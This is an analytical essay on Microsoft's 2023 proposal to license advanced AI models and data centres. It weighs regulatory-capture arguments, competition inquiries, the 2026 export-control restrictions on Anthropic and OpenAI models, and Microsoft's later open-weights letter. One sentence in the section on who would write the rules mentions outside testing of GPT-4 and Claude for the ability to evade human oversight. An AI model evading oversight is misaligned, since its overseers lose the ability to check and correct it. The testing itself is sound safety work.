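The deal does little to rebut the charge that Microsoft would gain from the data-centre licence, because Microsoft could sincerely support open models and still profit from a law that steered them into large data centres.

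Smith also told Axios that Microsoft was on course to spend about $50 billion on AI that year. He compared this with the CHIPS Act, the American semiconductor subsidy programme, which provides $52 billion over five years. He argued that AI needed large technology companies to fund its basic infrastructure. He may well be right, but that makes his earlier suggestion that a developer could build its own cloud less reassuring.

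### What the competition authorities found

Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union all examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In January 2024 the FTC ordered companies to hand over information about their AI investments and partnerships. On 17 January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on the partnerships that the largest cloud providers had formed with AI developers. In a headline that day, which Barnett cites, Bloomberg reported that the FTC said Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI raised antitrust concerns. A staff report can prompt a case, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

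The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for views on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and the European Commission also looked into it. Barnett, whose information runs to the end of 2025, writes that investigations of such partnerships had either stopped at an early stage or might still be continuing, and he sees little basis for intervention. Stopping an inquiry early does not clear a company of wrongdoing, although the original complaint had by then weakened because OpenAI had started using other cloud providers.

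British and European regulators have since examined Microsoft's market position more broadly. *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would subject it to closer supervision. The proposal covers business software such as Windows and office programs, not Azure as such. The CMA is concerned that Microsoft's commercial terms and the close links between its products make it hard for customers to leave. It also plans to investigate whether other AI providers can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

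Microsoft's software terms may also affect which cloud customers choose. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey in which American technology leaders said they chose Azure mainly to avoid fees, and called on regulators to act. The fees come from Microsoft's ordinary software licences and are unrelated to its AI licensing plan. If the respondents are right, though, some customers are already not choosing freely among "several vendors". However, customers who want a regulator to lower their bills have a reason to emphasise the fees.

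In June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Azure and Amazon's cloud business were "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places extra duties on the most powerful digital platforms. Neither met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (The News International, 2026). The Commission relied instead on their importance in the market, where Amazon ranked first and Azure second. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that a final decision was in draft. As of 6 December the Commission had still not designated either company, although two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026).

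These authorities' cases address some of the same issues as the AI Access Principles, but they are not audits of the principles because each authority applies its own laws. As a gatekeeper, Azure could face rules on unbundling its services and making them work with competitors' services, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. European developers could then rely on a regulator for some of the openness that Microsoft promised voluntarily in 2024.

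## Who would write the rules, and what Microsoft asked for later

Microsoft's plan left the most important decisions to an agency that did not yet exist. The agency would decide which models counted as highly capable, which tests a developer had to pass and how secure a data centre had to be. In 2023 many of the people best able to make these decisions worked for the companies the agency would license.

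In its May 2023 paper, Microsoft promised to share its "specialized knowledge" to help governments define the threshold for needing a licence. It also promised to help them set the licence requirements and to support enforcement, and it wanted "close coordination and information flows" between licence holders and their regulator. Microsoft would have advised the regulator on these rules while applying for licences itself.

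### How a regulator could come to depend on Microsoft

A company can gain this kind of influence without bribery or dishonesty. Suppose the agency must decide how developers should show that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. Microsoft has a test that works well on its own models and recommends it in good faith. If the agency adopts the test, Microsoft already has the staff and software to run it. A competitor with a different but equally good test has to switch or argue for an exception, and the officials who judge that argument may have learned the subject from Microsoft.

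One proposal in the 2023 paper would have suited Microsoft in this way. That January, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, had published a framework for managing AI risks. Microsoft had helped develop it and wrote that its own internal standard was already "closely aligned" with it. The paper proposed an executive order requiring vendors of critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they followed the framework. Microsoft would have had to change little, and its competitors might have had to change more, although Microsoft also suggested guidance for small and medium-sized organisations. NIST had also worked with civil society groups and other companies, so the close match may mean that Microsoft shaped the framework, or only that it had already adopted practices most experts agreed on.

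Microsoft also suggested that agencies use models like GPT-4 and products such as its own Copilot assistants to evaluate data. A regulator that took this advice would have relied on the companies it oversaw for tools as well as knowledge.

Keeping the companies out also carried a risk, because officials who had never seen a large training run could have set a threshold that missed dangerous models or caught harmless ones. Microsoft urged governments to hire more experts. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, would need people who could judge how aircraft makers use AI. This suggests that Microsoft was not hoping for an ignorant regulator, though the recommendation concerned existing agencies and not the new licensing body.

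Smith could also point to the independent oversight body in the Senate framework, which he endorsed along with its conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules can stop an official from owning Microsoft shares or leaving for a job there, but the agency would still need evaluators, its own or outside ones, who know how to test a model. Microsoft's paper notes that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for the ability to evade human oversight. The center needed the developers' cooperation, but an agency with the legal power to demand access could have hired similar testers.

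Supporters of regulating the most advanced models also saw the danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) warned that rules informed by private-sector expertise could be biased towards industry. They also warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and wanted a government that adopted it to be able to stop abuses of market dominance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, points out that many other special interests would also try to influence one. Competing lobbyists might have checked Microsoft's influence on questions such as fees and deadlines, but few would have known enough to contradict the company on technical questions.

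### What researchers mean by capture in AI policy

The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* mostly worried about a different kind of capture from the one Smith's critics described. They chiefly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily over others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13 and information management in nine. Of these, information management is closest to the dependence on company knowledge described above. Wei and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, technical expertise in government and civil society, and research funding that does not come from industry.

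These findings are about the industry in general and do not test Microsoft's licensing plan. Interviews with 17 people show what experts believe about influence but do not measure how often it changes a law.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the tactics of capture. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and combined their notes with a review of earlier research to list 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, officials moving to and from industry, and the sponsorship of research. The team then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection the experts had assembled and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

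That number is a poor measure of how much capture there is. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' own collection but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters, so the result depends heavily on which articles are chosen. The categories also leave room for judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and before they discussed their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation.

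Birhane and colleagues also define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. They count a company's disregard of existing law, such as copyright or privacy law, as a mechanism of capture. Breaking a rule may weaken a regulator, but it differs from persuading the regulator to write a favourable rule. They name Microsoft as one of the "Big AI" companies but do not discuss its licensing plan. The justification for capture they found most often was that regulation stifles innovation, an argument Smith's critics made against him.

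Microsoft's role in an earlier debate, over a facial recognition law in Washington State, fits the experts' fears better. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to halt the technology until it met strict conditions, while Microsoft favoured rules. In December 2018 the company had published a list of what a law should contain, including independent testing and human review of important decisions. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* describes Microsoft's aims as including "to take a ban from the table" and treats the episode as an apparent case of capture. On that reading, Microsoft asked for regulation to avoid something stricter. That motive is harder to attribute to the licensing plan, because no American ban on advanced models was close to becoming law in 2023.

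Critics can therefore accuse Microsoft of capture whether it seeks strict rules or weak ones. Either accusation could be right, but unless critics give the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require, any position the company takes will count as evidence of capture.

### From licences to "new barriers"

On 1 November 2024 Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a joint statement, *AI for startups* (Nadella et al., 2024), with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed even the reporting duties in Biden's executive order. They wrote that governments should adopt regulation "only if its benefits outweigh its costs" and should count the burden on start-ups among those costs. They wanted laws to focus on people who misuse AI and to "avoid creating new barriers to business formation". They also asked for rules that protect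 open source, but did not mention AI licensing.

A licence could still pass a cost-benefit test. But a law focused on misuse mainly targets people who use a model to do harm, whereas Microsoft's 2023 plan would have required developers to get approval first. The signatories admitted that their companies "might not agree on everything", so the statement may show only where their views overlapped. Even so, Smith signed a warning against barriers to entry without explaining how the licence he had requested would avoid becoming one.

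Six months later he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted light regulation and attacked European-style rules. In *Transcript*, an account of the hearing for Tech Policy Press, Lima-Strong (2025) summarises Smith, Altman and two other executives as urging a hands-off approach. Altman, who had proposed licences himself two years earlier, had moved furthest, telling the senators that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong's summary attributes no such statement to Smith, but quotes him on competition with China, which he thought would depend on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". The hearing is good evidence that the industry's emphasis had changed, but weaker evidence that Smith had come to oppose licensing.

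### The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system. The same month, the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to make Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models, and at first only government-vetted partners could use them. Both restrictions were short, with Fable 5 returning in early July and GPT-5.6 reaching the public by 9 July, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026).

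*Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed critics compared this to a licensing regime without legislation. The comparison is apt in one respect, since a company could not freely sell its model until officials were satisfied. But a licensing law would normally specify what a company must do to win approval, and the government had published no standard for either decision and had not disclosed who counted as a "trusted partner". Legal experts also doubted that export controls, which lawmakers had not designed for online AI services, would have survived a court challenge.

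In an interview with Nolan published on 9 July, Smith called the situation "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and complained that businesses could not plan. He thought the government was right to act on the risk from Fable and that frontier models needed assessment before release, but he objected that officials had only one tool, export controls. "The government doesn't have the tools it needs," he said, while warning it not to be "heavy-handed". This is closer to his 2023 position than to the statement with Andreessen Horowitz, but he did not call for licensing again.

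Microsoft had a commercial reason for concern. Foreign politicians had taken the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as a warning against relying on American technology, and Smith said that customers abroad would not buy without confidence in "continuity of supply". An incumbent can thus want formal, published rules to make its own business more predictable rather than to shut out rivals.

The restrictions first applied to two of the leading developers, one of them Microsoft's partner. They show that American officials were willing to act against large AI companies, which is evidence against the simplest prediction of capture, that the government would do whatever those companies wanted. But this evidence is limited, because officials responding to an urgent security risk have little time to grow close to a company, whereas a licensing agency would deal with the same applicants year after year.

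The episode is even weaker evidence about barriers to entry. A compute threshold would also apply to the leaders first, but critics worried about the lasting cost of compliance once smaller developers had to comply. The 2026 restrictions imposed no such cost and ended within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI could wait that long, but a start-up with one product and three months of cash might not have survived the delay.

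The restrictions weaken one assumption behind the case against licensing, that developers would be free to release what they liked without a statute. If officials will block models anyway, the alternative to a formal licence may be an informal one. That could be worse for small companies, because a large company's lobbyists can ask officials what they want, while a newcomer has to guess. A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline and allow appeals. It could also turn occasional interventions into a permanent requirement for many more developers.

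### Open weights, brakes and incident reports

On 24 July 2026, two weeks after Smith's interview, Microsoft published an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also argued that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves "critical technology in the hands of a few providers".

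Critics of the 2023 plan had made much the same argument. That year Microsoft had written that many experts thought secrecy about model weights would be "essential for security", and its "know your cloud" duty would have been almost impossible for an open-weight developer to meet. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. This is persuasive for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and repair a weakness before someone exploits it. It is less persuasive for Smith's 2023 example of an academic whose model helps someone create a virus, because vaccinating a population takes longer than updating software.

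The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, and the letter does not mention licences for closed models. Microsoft could therefore have signed it and still supported a licence for GPT-6 or its successors, though not easily the whole 2023 scheme.

Smith's public position moved back towards regulation that autumn. "Your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he told the BBC, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, reports that he called for global regulation with an emergency brake for developers. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, says he also wanted mandatory incident reports. Microsoft had proposed a similar brake in 2023 for AI systems controlling critical infrastructure.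 Neither a brake nor an incident report requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so both would be easier for a small company to accept than a licence.

### Self-interest, safety or politics

If Microsoft wanted licences to exclude competitors, it should have kept asking for them while it had competitors, and it should have resisted protection for open-weight models. Its public record from late 2024 suggests it did neither. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for "regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades, and have more often exploited existing rules. Microsoft's 2023 request for a new regulator would be an exception.

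A broader version of the self-interest explanation fits better, namely that Microsoft's interests changed as its business moved beyond OpenAI's closed models, for instance through the Mistral deal. If so, Microsoft should support openness more strongly as it earns more from hosting other companies' models, and the statements of 2024 and 2026 follow that pattern. But almost any position can serve some part of a company this large. To make the explanation testable, a critic would have to name in advance a rule they expect Microsoft to oppose, such as a duty on licensed data centres to charge competitors the same prices as partners.

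If Smith was instead motivated by sincere concern for safety, his demands should have grown, or at least continued, as models became more capable. His warnings in 2026 and his support for government action on Fable are consistent with this. But models improved greatly between May 2023 and November 2024, and the joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz still omitted licences without giving a reason. Smith may have concluded that licences were the wrong tool, or that he could protect the public better by asking for something Congress might pass, but either would be easier to believe if he had explained it publicly.

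The same law can also have sincere supporters and supporters who profit from it. Economists call this the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers gained customers. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In the theory, the two roles usually belong to different people, but a company president can believe in a safety rule and also know it will help sales.

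Adaptation to politics best explains the timing of Microsoft's requests. Smith asked for licences when leading senators were proposing them, stressed competition with China to a chairman who disliked regulation, and asked for clear rules once an administration had begun to restrict models without them. But the statement with Andreessen Horowitz came four days before the 2024 presidential election, so Trump's victory cannot have caused it, although Microsoft may have been preparing for either result. Adaptation also does not easily explain why Smith asked for regulation in July 2026, just after remarking that "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation".

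Politics also explains the timing of a company's statements better than it explains the company's aims, since a company would choose when to speak whether it cared only about safety or only about profit. Better evidence of Microsoft's aims would be what its lobbyists requested in private between late 2024 and early 2026, when the company said nothing publicly about licences. If they continued to press for a licensing agency, then mostly Microsoft's public presentation had changed. Microsoft had abandoned the policy that its critics considered most valuable to it if its lobbyists worked against such an agency.
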